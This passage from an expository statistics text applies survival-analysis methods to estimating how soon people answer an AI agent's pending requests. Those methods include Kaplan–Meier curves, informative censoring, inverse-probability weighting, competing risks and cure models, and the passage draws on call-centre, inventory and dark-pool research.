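With twelve requests, the agent can say very little about the payment. To narrow the last interval to about ten percentage points either side of 40%, it would need about 92 past requests watched from minute 10 to minute 30. If five in twelve requests qualify, as they do here, the log would have to contain about 220 requests.

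Even these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* (2022) points out that Greenwood's formula understates the variance in small samples. Software packages also differ in their default interval, as *Simple imputation method for meta-analysis of survival rates* (2025) notes, so a developer should choose the method explicitly.

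Each interval also applies to only one waiting time. An agent that compares several possible timeouts reads many points off the same curve, so the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is much higher than 5%. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* (2022) reports a simulation of 1,000 samples of 200 waits each, with some waits cut off at random. In 61.2% of the samples, the true curve went outside the 95% limits somewhere in the range examined. Simultaneous confidence bands are wider limits designed to contain the whole curve over a chosen range.

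### Adding up the answer rate

The survival curve doesn't show directly whether people become less likely to answer as the silence grows. The Nelson–Aalen estimate is better suited to that. It adds the fractions that the Kaplan–Meier formula subtracts from 1:

Ĥ(t) = Σ dⱼ/rⱼ, summing over all tⱼ ≤ t

Ĥ(t) estimates the total of the answer rate from sending to minute t, and its slope estimates the rate at that minute. In the log, Ĥ reaches 0.385 by minute 10, 0.835 by minute 30 and 1.335 by minute 60. Its slope averages about 3.9% per minute over the first ten minutes, 2.3% over the next twenty and 1.7% over the last thirty, so a plot of Ĥ against waiting time would gradually flatten.

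The agent could also forecast from Ĥ using S(t) = exp(−H(t)), which gives nearly the Kaplan–Meier estimate when risk sets are large. Borgan considers the difference unimportant in most cases, but it is noticeable in a log this small. By this method, the chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 is 1 − exp(−0.45) = 36%, compared with 40% from the Kaplan–Meier curve.

The agent can also estimate the answer rate for each stretch of the wait by dividing the number of answers by the total minutes that requests spent pending in it. The twelve requests spent 98 minutes pending before minute 10 and received four answers, a rate of 4.1% per minute. From minute 10 to 30 there were two answers in 75 minutes (2.7%), and from 30 to 60 there was one in 45 (2.2%). The middle rate gives a forecast of 1 − exp(−20 × 2/75) = 41% for the payment. The agent can update these rates easily because it only has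 to store two running totals for each stretch.

### One rate for the whole wait

If the agent treats the entire wait as a single stretch, it gets the constant-rate estimate, which is 7/218, or 3.2% per minute. The corrected mean of 31 minutes is the inverse of this rate. Technion's *Customers’ (Im)Patience & Abandonment; Hazard Rates*, a set of lecture notes on service engineering, explains the estimate with coin flips. Each minute of waiting is one flip, and heads means an answer. A timed-out request is a run of tails that stopped early, and its flips count like any others, so the agent has seen seven heads in 218 flips.

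The same result follows from the likelihood. With a constant rate λ, an answer at minute y contributes λe^(−λy) and a timeout at minute y contributes e^(−λy), so the product over all the requests is λ⁷e^(−218λ). Its logarithm is 7 ln λ − 218λ, and the derivative, 7/λ − 218, is zero at λ = 7/218.

Under this model the chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes is 1 − exp(−20 × 7/218) = 47%, with an approximate 95% interval from 26% to 74%. This interval is much narrower than the Kaplan–Meier interval of 12% to 87%, because the model uses all seven answers to forecast any part of the wait, while the curve uses only the two between minutes 10 and 30. But the narrower interval is valid only if the rate is constant.

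An invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all requests reach someone at their desk, who takes five minutes to answer on average, and half reach someone who is away, who takes 100 minutes on average. The answer rate is constant within each group but not for all requests combined. The true mean is 52.5 minutes, and the true chance of an answer in the twenty minutes after a ten-minute silence is 29%. The next table shows what the constant-rate estimate would give from a very long log.

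| Timeout on every request | Estimated mean (minutes) | Estimated chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14 | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 35 | 44% |
| True value | 52.5 | 29% |

The people are the same in both logs, but the estimate changes because it averages the answer rate over the minutes the agent watched, and a ten-minute timeout restricts those minutes to the period when people at their desks are answering. With 60-minute timeouts, the Kaplan–Meier curve would approach the correct 29%. With ten-minute timeouts, it would stop at minute 10 and give no forecast beyond that, which is much better than confidently forecasting 75%.

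### A bank's call centre

*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) is the closest worked precedent for analysing this kind of log. It covers every call to a small Israeli bank's call centre during 1999. About 450,000 callers asked to speak to a member of staff. Around 80% of them got through, and the rest hung up first.

Each call involves two times, how long the caller would have to wait to reach someone and how long they are willing to wait, and the record shows only the shorter. If the caller hangs up after one minute, their patience is known exactly, but the wait they would have faced is right-censored at one minute. If a member of staff picks up after two minutes, the wait is known exactly and the patience is censored at two. Brown and colleagues therefore applied the Kaplan–Meier method twice to the same calls, swapping the roles of answer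 and hang-up. They assumed that the two times are independent given the caller's circumstances, and they acknowledge that this is open to question.

An AI agent is in the caller's position. Its timeout corresponds to hanging up, and the response time T corresponds to how long a caller would wait if they never hung up. The agent's task is easier than the researchers' in one respect, because the agent sets its own timeout and can log it.

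The Technion notes use round figures from the bank to show how much censoring matters. The 360,000 callers who got through had waited two minutes on average, and the 90,000 who hung up had waited one. These averages underestimate how long callers need to wait and how long they are willing to wait, because each leaves out the censored calls. All the calls together add up to 810,000 waiting minutes. Dividing by the number who got through gives an average required wait of 2.25 minutes, and dividing by the number who hung up gives an average patience of nine minutes. The correction is small for the required wait, which was censored in only a fifth of calls, and ninefold for patience, which was censored in four fifths. An agent that times out on most of its requests should expect a correction closer to the ninefold one.

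With a sample of about 48,000 calls, Brown and colleagues could estimate rates over very short intervals. They divided the number of events in each interval by the number of callers still waiting at its start and by the interval's length. They used one-second intervals early in the wait and lengthened them later, when fewer callers remained, so that each would contain at least four expected events. The rate of being served fell gradually from about 0.008 to 0.005 per second, so the chance of getting through within the next minute fell from about 38% to 26%. The researchers call the rate fairly constant but suggest that the decline may merit further investigation. An agent asking busy colleagues would probably see a steeper decline, since the bank's staff were there to take calls and served them roughly in order of arrival.

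The rate at which callers hung up was more irregular. It peaked within the first few seconds and again at about 60 seconds, close to the times when the system played a message about the queue. A constant-rate model would have missed both peaks. An agent that sends reminders should look for similar peaks in its answer rate, using intervals short enough to show them.

Heavy censoring also made the curves harder to summarise. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of a mean is biased if the longest observation is censored or if a large share of the observations are. In some cases so many callers had got through that the patience curve never fell to one half, so it gave no median either. Brown and colleagues instead used the first quartile, the time by which a quarter of callers would have given up.

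They then tested a constant-rate shortcut against these quartiles. If both rates are constant, the ratio of average patience to average required wait equals the number of callers served divided by the number who hung up. For each of 68 quarter-hours of the day, the researchers compared this ratio with the ratio of first quartiles from the Kaplan–Meier curves. The two were closely correlated (R² = 0.94), but the fitted line had a slope of 1.35 and an intercept of −1.82, instead of the 1 and 0 that constant rates would give. The shortcut distinguished patient periods from impatient ones well, even though the rates weren't constant, but it didn't give the right size for the ratio. An agent might use it to work out which colleagues tend to answer faster, but would need the actual rate to estimate the chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes.

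The quartiles also give a quick check on whether a constant answer rate is plausible. Under a constant rate, the first quartile is 0.288 times the mean and the median is 0.693 times the mean. In the twelve-request log, the first quartile of 5 minutes implies a mean of 17 minutes, while the median of 20 minutes implies a mean of 29. This difference is consistent with a declining answer rate, but with only twelve requests it could easily be chance.

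## When the timeout itself carries information

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that requests that timed out would later have been answered at the same rate as those the agent kept watching. If every request has the same timeout, this assumption can't cause an error. But an agent might well wait ten minutes on urgent requests and an hour on routine ones. Every request it is still watching at minute 20 is then routine, so it would be using answers to routine requests to guess what happened to the urgent ones.

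### The condition the estimate needs

At every waiting time t, the answer rate among the requests the agent is still watching must equal the answer rate among all unanswered requests, including those it has given up on. For a very short interval Δ,

lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) / Δ = h(t)

In practice this means that pending requests about to time out must be as likely to get an answer soon as other pending requests. If they are not, the timeout is informative. Brown and colleagues had to assume that a similar condition held for the bank's callers.

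The condition holds if the agent uses one fixed timeout for all requests, because C is then the same whatever T is, or if it draws the timeout at random. The condition usually fails if the agent sets the timeout by urgency, since people tend to answer urgent requests sooner. It also fails if the agent gives slow colleagues more time than quick ones, or gives up early when someone's status changes to "away". Medical researchers run into the same problem. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond poorly to a drug, who are more likely both to stop taking it and to move to another hospital, where the researchers lose track of them.

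The direction of the error depends on which requests the agent drops. If it drops requests that people would soon have answered, the curve stays too high and the agent underestimates the chance of an answer. Dropping requests whose responders have left makes the curve fall too fast, so the agent overestimates that chance. An agent that waits longer whenever it sees "typing…" also overestimates it, because it keeps the requests that are about to get an answer.

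### Urgent and routine requests in one log

Suppose half of an agent's requests are urgent and half are routine. People answer urgent requests at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute and routine ones at 0.01 per minute. The agent gives up on urgent requests after 10 minutes and on routine ones after 60. For 1,000 requests, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Urgent | Routine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
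| Sent | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unanswered at minute 10 | 184 | 452 | 636 |
| Still watched after minute 10 | 0 | 452 | 452 |
| Unanswered at minute 30, watched or not | 25 | 370 | 395 |

The agent watches every request until minute 10, and the pooled curve correctly falls to 0.636. After that, the risk set contains only routine requests, so the curve falls at their rate of 1% per minute and reaches 0.636 × e^(−0.2) = 0.52 by minute 30. The true figure is 0.40, and a longer log would not bring the estimate closer.

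The error is larger once a request has been pending for ten minutes. The pooled curve gives an 18% chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes. The true chance is 38% for a request of unknown type, 18% for a routine one and 86% for an urgent one. So the pooled forecast is right for routine requests but far too low for urgent ones, for which the agent most needs a forecast.

In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) calculated the size of this error for a population of five equal-sized groups with event rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The group with the highest event rate had the highest censoring rate in one version and the lowest in the other. Censoring removed about two thirds of the cases in both versions. The table gives their results in terms of requests.

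| True share unanswered | Pooled estimate if quick responders' requests time out soonest | Pooled estimate if slow responders' requests time out soonest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 44% |
| 40% | 48% | 32% |
| 20% | 31% | 9% |

Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only where censoring was both heavy and closely tied to the event rate. In data on 167 men with prostate cancer, where deaths from one cardiovascular cause censored deaths from another, the pooled curve stayed within 0.006 of one that adjusted for eight patient characteristics. An agent has less reason to expect small errors, because its requests often time out and it may set the timeouts using the same facts that predict how soon people answer.

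### Why a good fit proves nothing

The agent can't test for this kind of dependence using the minutes and marks in its log. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that for any recorded pattern of event times and censoring times, some model in which the two are independent reproduces it exactly.

Apart from chance variation, the office with urgent and routine requests could have the same answers and timeouts, at the same minutes, as a second office where all requests are alike. In the second office, the answer rate starts at 5.5% per minute, declines to 3.6% by minute 10 and then drops to 1%. The agent gives up on a random 29% of the requests still pending at minute 10, and on the rest at minute 60. But if the agent kept waiting, 52% of requests would still be unanswered after half an hour in the second office, compared with 40% in the first.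 If the log has no column for urgency or planned timeout, nobody can tell which office it came from, even with a million rows.

Some independent model always fits the data, so a good fit is no evidence of independence, though Tsiatis points out that researchers who assume independence are often pleased to see one. He also gives an example of how wrong the resulting curve can be. With the weaker of the two dependences he tried, if only one of two causes of death existed, the true chance of surviving to age 10 would be e^(−1), or 37%. The estimate that assumes independence is e^(−2), or 14%, even when calculated correctly.

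Recording covariates for each request can make the separate curves recoverable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which this works for two standard families of regression model. The result then depends on the chosen family being right.

Unlike Tsiatis's record, an agent's log can include the planned timeout of every request, even the answered ones. The agent can then compare requests with different planned timeouts over the minutes when it watched both. Within ten minutes, people in the first office answered 63% of the requests with a ten-minute timeout, but only 10% of those with a one-hour timeout. The two kinds of request clearly differ, so pooling them is a mistake. The comparison works only up to the shorter timeout. It also doesn't work for timeouts the agent changed during the wait, because the agent can't know when it would have given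 up on a request that was answered first. A sudden drop in the answer rate just after a common timeout, such as the drop from 3.6% to 1% at minute 10, is another warning sign, but not proof.

### Separate curves

The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate curve for each group within which timeouts are unrelated to answers. In the example, these groups are the urgent and the routine requests. To find the groups in a real log, the agent can look for facts that predict both censoring and the event, as the dermatology guide advises. A field that predicts short timeouts but is unrelated to response times does no harm.

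Separate curves remove the error in the example. The routine curve reaches 0.74 at minute 30 and the urgent curve reaches 0.37 at minute 10, both of which are correct. The urgent curve ends there, so the agent has no forecast, rather than a wrong one, for an urgent request that has been pending for ten minutes.

If the agent wants one figure for all its requests, it can average the group curves, weighting each by the group's share of requests sent. At minute 10, this gives ½ × 0.37 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.64. It can't do this for minute 30 because one group's number is missing.

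Grouping also has to rely on facts known at the start. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* distinguishes censoring that depends only on such facts from censoring that depends on what happens to a patient during the study. An agent that gives up when it sees "away" creates the second kind of censoring, because it can't group requests at minute 0 by a status change that comes at minute 8.

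### Weighting the requests that remain

Inverse-probability weighting can account for facts that emerge during the wait. If the agent kept one in four requests of some kind, each kept request counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar requests the agent dropped.

Suppose 100 requests are pending at minute 10, and the responder's status has changed to "away" for 40 of them. The agent keeps the other 60 open, along with 10 of the 40 chosen at random, and drops the remaining 30. Over the next twenty minutes, 30 of the 60 responders who are present answer, and 1 of the 10 who are away does.

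| | Watched | Answered | Weight | Weighted number watched | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 60 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Away | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 31 | | 100 | 34 |

The chance of an answer is 31/70, or 44%, without weights and 34/100, or 34%, with them. The weighted figure is the rate the agent would expect to have seen if it had kept all 100 requests open.

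For a whole curve, the agent replaces the counts in the Kaplan–Meier formula with sums of weights. If it might have given up on request i at several points, the weight is a product:

wᵢ(t) = ∏ 1/(1 − pᵢₖ), over all points k up to t

Here pᵢₖ is the chance that the agent gives up on the request at point k, given what it knows by then. A request that survived a 50% chance of being dropped at minute 10 and a 20% chance at minute 20 has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes how medical researchers estimate these chances by regression, because they don't know why patients drop out. An agent that drops requests by a rule with a known random element can log the chance instead.

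The weights change the estimate only if they differ between requests. *Informative Censoring*, on hospital deaths from COVID-19, introduces the method with an example of 100 patients. By day 30, 80 have gone home, so each of the remaining 20 counts five times. If every remaining patient had a weight of five, deaths and the risk set would both grow fivefold and the estimated death rate would stay the same. The method corrects the estimate by giving more weight to remaining patients who resemble those who left.

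Weighting fails completely if the agent never keeps a certain kind of request open. In the urgent and routine example, no urgent request remains after minute 10, so there are none to weight. If the agent keeps only one in a hundred, the weight is 100 and a single answer can change the forecast substantially. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists such extreme weights among the method's weaknesses, along with its need for a correct model of the censoring and for data on everything that affects both censoring and outcome. Even moderate weights reduce precision. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 70 requests above, this is 100²/(60 × 1 + 10 × 16), or about 45.

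### Worst-case bounds

If the agent doesn't know what happened after its timeouts, it can still work out the two extremes. At one extreme nobody would ever have answered the timed-out requests, and at the other everybody would have answered immediately after the timeout.

In the log of twelve requests, eight were still pending at minute 10. By minute 30, two of those had been answered and the agent had given up on three. The chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 is therefore at least 2/8 (25%) and at most 5/8 (63%). The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 40% is within this range. In the urgent and routine example, the share unanswered at minute 30 must be between 37% and 55%, which includes both the true 40% and the misleading 52%.

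Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* describes bounds of this kind as sharp at each point in time, so the agent can narrow them only by making an assumption. Slud and Rubinstein propose one about ρ, the answer rate among requests the agent has given up on divided by the rate among those it is still watching. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corresponds to ρ = 1, and the two extremes to ρ = 0 and ρ = ∞.

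At each answer, if n requests are in the risk set, their method gives each timed-out request that is still unanswered a chance of ρ/(n − 1 + ρ) of getting an answer at the same moment. In the twelve-request log, the relevant answers came at minute 15, with five requests in the risk set, and at minute 20, with four. If ρ is 2, the chance that a request dropped at minute 10 is still unanswered at minute 30 is

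(1 − 2/6) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.40

Of the eight requests, three are known to be unanswered at minute 30, and the three dropped ones add an expected 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 unanswered requests. The chance of an answer is therefore 1 − 4.2/8, or 48%. With ρ = ½, the same steps give 34%. If the agent is confident that the two rates differ by no more than a factor of two, it can narrow the range from 25–63% to 34–48%. Neither range accounts for the small size of the log, which adds considerable uncertainty.

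For the prostate-cancer patients, the same factor of two narrowed the bounds at 51 months from 17–43% to 26–36%. But a factor of two is sometimes too small. In the urgent and routine example, people answer the dropped requests at ten times the rate of the watched ones. Limiting ρ to between ½ and 2 would put the share unanswered at minute 30 between 49% and 54%, which excludes the true 40%. The agent could have avoided this error by checking the first ten minutes, when it watched both groups and the rates already differed tenfold.

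### The limit at the longest timeout

None of these methods gives the agent data on what happens after its longest timeout. Beyond that point, the Kaplan–Meier curve is undefined, there are no observations to weight, and the worst-case bounds are at their widest. A parametric model would still produce an estimate, but it would come from the assumed shape of the response-time distribution.

Researchers in stock control have studied this limit through the newsvendor problem, in which a shop decides how much to order before it knows the demand. If the shop sells out, it learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock, so its record of demand is right-censored. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, call the largest past order the observable boundary. They prove that if the best order quantity lies beyond this boundary, every method leaves some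 avoidable cost in the worst case, even with infinitely many days of sales data.

For an agent, the boundary is its own longest timeout. An agent whose log contains waits of up to ten minutes can learn whether five minutes would have been enough, but not whether fifteen would have been better. The agent also moves the boundary as it learns. If it cuts its timeout from thirty minutes to ten after a bad week, it stops collecting the answers that could show the cut was a mistake. The shrinking timeout described earlier persists for this reason, even if the agent's estimate of the curve up to minute ten is unbiased.

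### Logging what arrives after the timeout

The easiest way to extend the boundary is for the agent to keep listening for answers after it stops waiting for them. Agents tend to stop both at once, but an agent that has to decide at minute 10 can still record an answer that comes at minute 14 if the channel stays open. In the example, the agent would see about 159 more answers to urgent requests between minutes 10 and 30. The urgent curve would continue to minute 30, and the pooled curve would be correct up to that point, because the agent would have watched every request for the whole half hour.

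For this to work, the agent has to keep listening for the same length of time after every timeout and, as before, log continued silence as well as late answers. It should also mark which answers came after it had acted, because someone who sees that the payment has gone through may reply at once to object. Late answers are most reliable when the person can't tell that the agent has already acted.

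### Keeping a few requests open on purpose

Where late answers are unreliable or the channel closes, the agent can keep a few randomly chosen requests open past the usual timeout. At minute 10, for example, it might keep waiting until minute 60 with a probability of one in ten. Each extended request then gets a weight of ten from minute 10 onwards.

In the urgent and routine example, 184 of every 1,000 requests are urgent and unanswered at minute 10. The agent would extend about 18 of them, and about 16 of those would get an answer by minute 30. With the weights, the agent would estimate 159 urgent and 82 routine answers from 636 pending requests, or 38%, which is the true figure. Without the weights, it would estimate 21%, because urgent requests would still be badly underrepresented.

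The agent needs about 45 extended waits to estimate the 86% chance for urgent requests to within about ten percentage points. Collecting them takes roughly 2,400 requests if the agent extends one in ten of the waits that time out, or about 1,000 if it extends one in four. The extensions add little waiting time because each one ends as soon as the answer comes. They last ten minutes on average here, so all 45 together add about seven and a half hours.

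The agent should extend a wait only where waiting is safe, for instance when it needs approval for a draft that nobody will read before tomorrow. If it never extends requests with a hard deadline, the later part of the curve describes only requests without one, and the agent has to use bounds or an assumption about ρ for the rest. It also has to choose at random among the safe requests, because extending the waits that look promising would make its timeouts informative again.

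In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) calculated how much a few such observations are worth to a shop. They measured worst-case regret, the expected extra cost over the best possible order under the least favourable pattern of demand. When stock was always at 70% of the highest possible demand, the regret of a shop using the Kaplan–Meier estimate stopped falling after a few tens of days. With 100 days of data, having full stock on just one day lowered the regret by about 20%, and having it on five days lowered the regret by a factor of three. Keeping stock at 90% on all 100 days had about the same effect as those five days of full stock.

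These figures are for one ratio of costs, and they depend on a stock level high enough to meet any demand. An agent has no equivalent, because some people never answer and even its longest waits will leave some requests censored. Still, the result suggests that a few long waits can be more useful than many additional short ones.

Kumar and Mouchtaki also tested a shop that treats its sales as the full demand. As censored days accumulated, its regret approached the same high level whether it had ten days of full stock or none. An agent that records timeouts as answers would likewise lose the benefit of its long waits.

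### Learning from one's own limits in share trading and stock control

Two lines of work study a learner that keeps adjusting its own limit. *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2012) considers a trader who must divide an order among several dark pools, which are exchanges that don't reveal how many shares are on offer. If the trader sends 500 shares to a pool and sells them all, the trader learns only that the pool could have taken at least 500.

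Their algorithm re-estimates the Kaplan–Meier curve for each pool after every order and divides the next order as if the curves were correct. For each pool it also keeps a cut-off, the largest quantity for which it has enough data. It sets the chance of selling one share beyond the cut-off equal to the chance for the last share within it, so that a few unlucky early orders don't leave a pool unexplored. Ganchev and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm comes close to the best division in nearly all later rounds. The time it needs grows only polynomially with the number of pools, the size of the order and the required precision.

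The proof allows each order to depend on everything that happened before, which matters for an agent that adjusts its timeouts as it learns. Ganchev and colleagues assume that the number of shares available in each round is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, so past rounds give the trader no information about the current draw beyond that distribution. By the same reasoning, an agent can base its timeout on all its earlier requests without making the timeout informative, as long as people's habits stay the same. But the timeout would be informative if the agent based it on a sign that this particular person had just left.

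The guarantee is theoretical, because with orders of up to 60 shares, a tolerance of one share and a 5% chance of error, the formula for the cut-off requires about 360 million relevant observations before it reaches ten shares. For their experiments, Ganchev and colleagues replaced the Kaplan–Meier curve with a simple parametric model, because the curve fitted their sparse data too closely and predicted new data poorly. They also had to use a simulator, since trading records can't show what a larger order would have achieved. In the simulation, the algorithm sold 13.5% of the shares in large orders, compared with 13.6% for the ideal division and 10.0% for an equal one. Ganchev and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the algorithm, because the simulator used the same parametric model.

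An agent can't copy the optimistic step directly. In a dark pool, a curve that stays high means the pool can take more shares, so the trader has a reason to send more. For a waiting agent, a high curve means continued silence, which is a reason to give up. To explore, the agent would have to assume that the curve keeps falling after its last well-observed minute. The trader must also place the whole order somewhere, which forces some exploration, whereas an agent doesn't have to wait at all.

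*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) applies the same kind of loop to a shop that repeatedly sets its stock from past sales. If demand comes in whole units, the paper's policies converge to the best stock levels with probability one. For other kinds of demand, only computer experiments suggest convergence. An agent that logs waits in whole minutes fits the whole-unit case. But the theorem concerns the long run, and Kumar and Mouchtaki note that it gives no guarantee for a limited amount of data.

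*A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (2010) proves a similar result for airline seats, using a different estimator that avoids the downward spiral. Its forecast converges to the true demand distribution only for values below the best limit. Such a learner estimates only the part of the curve that its current decision requires, so an agent whose deadlines later lengthen would have to start exploring again.

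Choosing the wrong limit also has different consequences for a shop and an agent. A shop that orders too much is left with unsold stock, and one that orders too little loses more the further it falls short, so the best order is a fixed percentile of demand. An agent that is prepared to wait an hour loses nothing by it if the answer comes after five minutes, and if it gives up too early, it misses the answer whether it was one minute short or forty. Its best timeout generally isn't a fixed percentile of the response time, so it can use Huh and colleagues' method for estimating the curve, but not their rule for choosing the limit.

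## Requests that are withdrawn, answered by someone else or never answered

An agent sometimes withdraws a request because it has found the missing fact in its files, and sometimes a colleague replies before the person it asked. Both are competing events, because they end the request before that person answers. Other requests stay open and never get an answer. In each case, "the chance of an answer" can mean more than one thing, so the agent has to choose a meaning before it can estimate that chance.

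### Two chances of an answer

Suppose people answer at a constant rate of 0.02 per minute and the agent withdraws requests at the same rate. If the agent treats withdrawals as censored, like timeouts, a long log gives it a chance of an answer within an hour of

1 − e^(−0.02 × 60) = 70%

But requests leave the pending group at 0.04 per minute, and only half of those that leave do so with an answer. The share that people actually answer within an hour is

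0.02/0.04 × (1 − e^(−0.04 × 60)) = 45%

The agent withdraws just as many, and 9% are still open after the hour.

Both figures are correct. The 70% is the chance of an answer if the agent never withdrew a request, and the 45% is the chance given that it sometimes does. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call these the risk with and without "elimination of competing events". A withdrawal counts as censoring if the agent wants the first figure, because nobody knows when the answer would have come, but not if it wants the second, because the request is known to have ended without an answer.

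An agent deciding whether to keep waiting for the manager needs the first figure, which estimates the chance of an answer if the request stays open. The second figure is useful for forecasting workload, such as how many of today's hundred requests people will answer. It also depends on how often the agent withdraws requests. If a better search tool doubled the rate of withdrawals to 0.04 per minute, the share answered within an hour would drop from 45% to 32%, even though people would be as responsive as before.

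To estimate the risk of dying from prostate cancer if all other deaths were eliminated, researchers have to imagine a way of eliminating them, and Young and colleagues point out that nobody has specified one. An agent doesn't have this problem when it estimates the chance that a human would answer if it withdrew no requests, because it can stop withdrawing them.

### The Aalen–Johansen estimate

The Aalen–Johansen estimate gives the chance as things actually go from a log that also contains timeouts. At each answer time tⱼ, it multiplies the chance that a request is still open by the fraction of open requests that get an answer at that moment, and adds up the results. In the form that *Adverse events in single-arm clinical trials with non-fatal time-to-event efficacy endpoint* uses for side effects of a treatment, it is

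F̂(t) = Σ Ĝ(tⱼ−) · dⱼ/rⱼ, summing over all tⱼ ≤ t

As before, dⱼ is the number of answers and rⱼ is the size of the risk set. Ĝ(tⱼ−) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance that a request is still open just before tⱼ, where answers and withdrawals both count as endings.

Suppose two of the three ten-minute timeouts in the log of twelve requests were really withdrawals.

| Minute | Event | Risk set | Still open just before | Added to share answered | Added to share withdrawn |
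|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 8 | Four answers | 12 to 9 | 1.000 to 0.750 | 0.333 | |
| 10 | Two withdrawals, one timeout | 8 | 0.667 | | 0.167 |
| 15 | Answer | 5 | 0.500 | 0.100 | |
| 20 | Answer | 4 | 0.400 | 0.100 | |
| 45 | Answer | 2 | 0.300 | 0.150 | |

The agent estimates that within an hour of a request being sent, people have answered 68% of requests, it has withdrawn 17%, and 15% are still open. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share answered, which treats withdrawals as censored, was 80%.

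For a request that is already pending, the agent divides the share answered during the coming interval by the share still open now. The payment's chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 is (0.100 + 0.100)/0.500 = 40%, the same as before, because the log has no withdrawals after minute 10. If answers and withdrawals each had a constant rate of 0.02 per minute, the two methods would give different results. The chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes would be 33% if the agent kept the request open and 28% if it went on withdrawing requests as usual.

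The agent could also count its timeouts as endings. Then no requests are censored, and the estimate is 7 out of 12, or 58%. That share was a poor forecast of how people respond, but it correctly describes how often this agent gets an answer, given its habits of waiting and withdrawing requests.

### When the agent finds the answer itself

The Aalen–Johansen estimate is valid however withdrawals and answers are related, as long as the timeouts are uninformative. The 70% figure also assumes that withdrawn requests, if left open, would have been as likely to get an answer soon as the requests the agent did leave open. Neither assumption can be confirmed from the log.

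There is good reason to doubt that withdrawals are unrelated to how quickly a person would answer, because questions that the agent can settle by searching its files are often ones that a person could settle in a sentence. Suppose half the questions are easy. People answer them at a rate of 0.06 per minute, and the agent withdraws them at the same rate. The other half are hard, so people answer them at 0.01 per minute, and the agent never withdraws them.

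| Chance of an answer within an hour | Result |
|---|---|
| True chance if the agent never withdrew | 71% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate, withdrawals censored | 60% |
| True share answered as things go | 48% |
| Aalen–Johansen estimate | 48% |

As with the urgent and routine requests, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too low because the agent drops the questions that people answer fastest. It would be too high if the agent started searching only after the person's status changed to "away". If the manager reads the question and updates a shared document instead of replying, the agent finds the fact there and records a withdrawal, even though the manager has in effect answered.

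The methods for informative timeouts also apply here. Separate curves for easy and hard questions would correct the estimate in the example, provided the agent can tell them apart when it sends them. The agent could also leave a few randomly chosen requests open after finding the answer, but this is more wasteful than extending a timeout, because a person may spend time on a question that nobody needs answered.

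### Answers from someone else

If the agent asks a manager and a deputy replies, how the reply is recorded should depend on what the agent needed. The reply is an answer if either person's approval will do. If the agent is estimating how quickly the manager responds, the reply is a competing event.

Suppose the manager and the deputy each answer at a rate of 0.02 per minute, and neither answers once the other has. Separate Kaplan–Meier estimates would give each of them a 70% chance of answering within an hour. Each figure is the chance if the other person never answered, so the two can't be added, and doing so would give 140%. The Aalen–Johansen estimates are 45% each and, summed before rounding, give 91%, which is the chance that the agent gets an answer from one of them within the hour.

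Other endings are harder to classify. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times* (SAVVY), a study of side effects in drug trials, counts an event as competing if it prevents a side effect from happening or being recorded and a patient would see it as part of the illness or treatment. Stopping treatment therefore counts, because nobody records side effects afterwards. The researchers also repeated the analysis with death as the only competing event, to see how much the definition mattered. An agent could make the same comparison for a request it closed because the whole task was cancelled.

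In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) show how wrongly censoring deaths can change an explanation as well as an estimate. They analysed 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. With those deaths censored, the estimated chance of relapse was 15.3% for patients aged 30 or under and 13.4% for older ones. The Aalen–Johansen estimates were 14.0% and 10.9%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures between the groups, which contradicts its description of the curves.) In a model with a "cured" group, older patients appeared somewhat more likely never to relapse, which Putter and Andersen interpret as older patients more often dying first.

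An agent comparing colleagues should look at each one's shares of answered, withdrawn and open requests together. A colleague who has given few answers may be unresponsive, or may get the questions that the agent tends to solve on its own.

### Requests that nobody will ever answer

A request that went to a junk folder, or to someone who has left the company, may never get an answer. The mixture model, which medical statisticians call a cure model because some patients never relapse, assumes that a share p of requests never gets an answer. The rest follow an ordinary survival curve Sᵤ(t), which falls to zero:

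S(t) = p + (1 − p) · Sᵤ(t)

When the agent sends a request, the chance that an answer will ever come is 1 − p. After t minutes of silence, all the never-answered requests are still pending, but only a fraction Sᵤ(t) of the others. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer ever comes | T > t) = (1 − p) · Sᵤ(t) / [p + (1 − p) · Sᵤ(t)]

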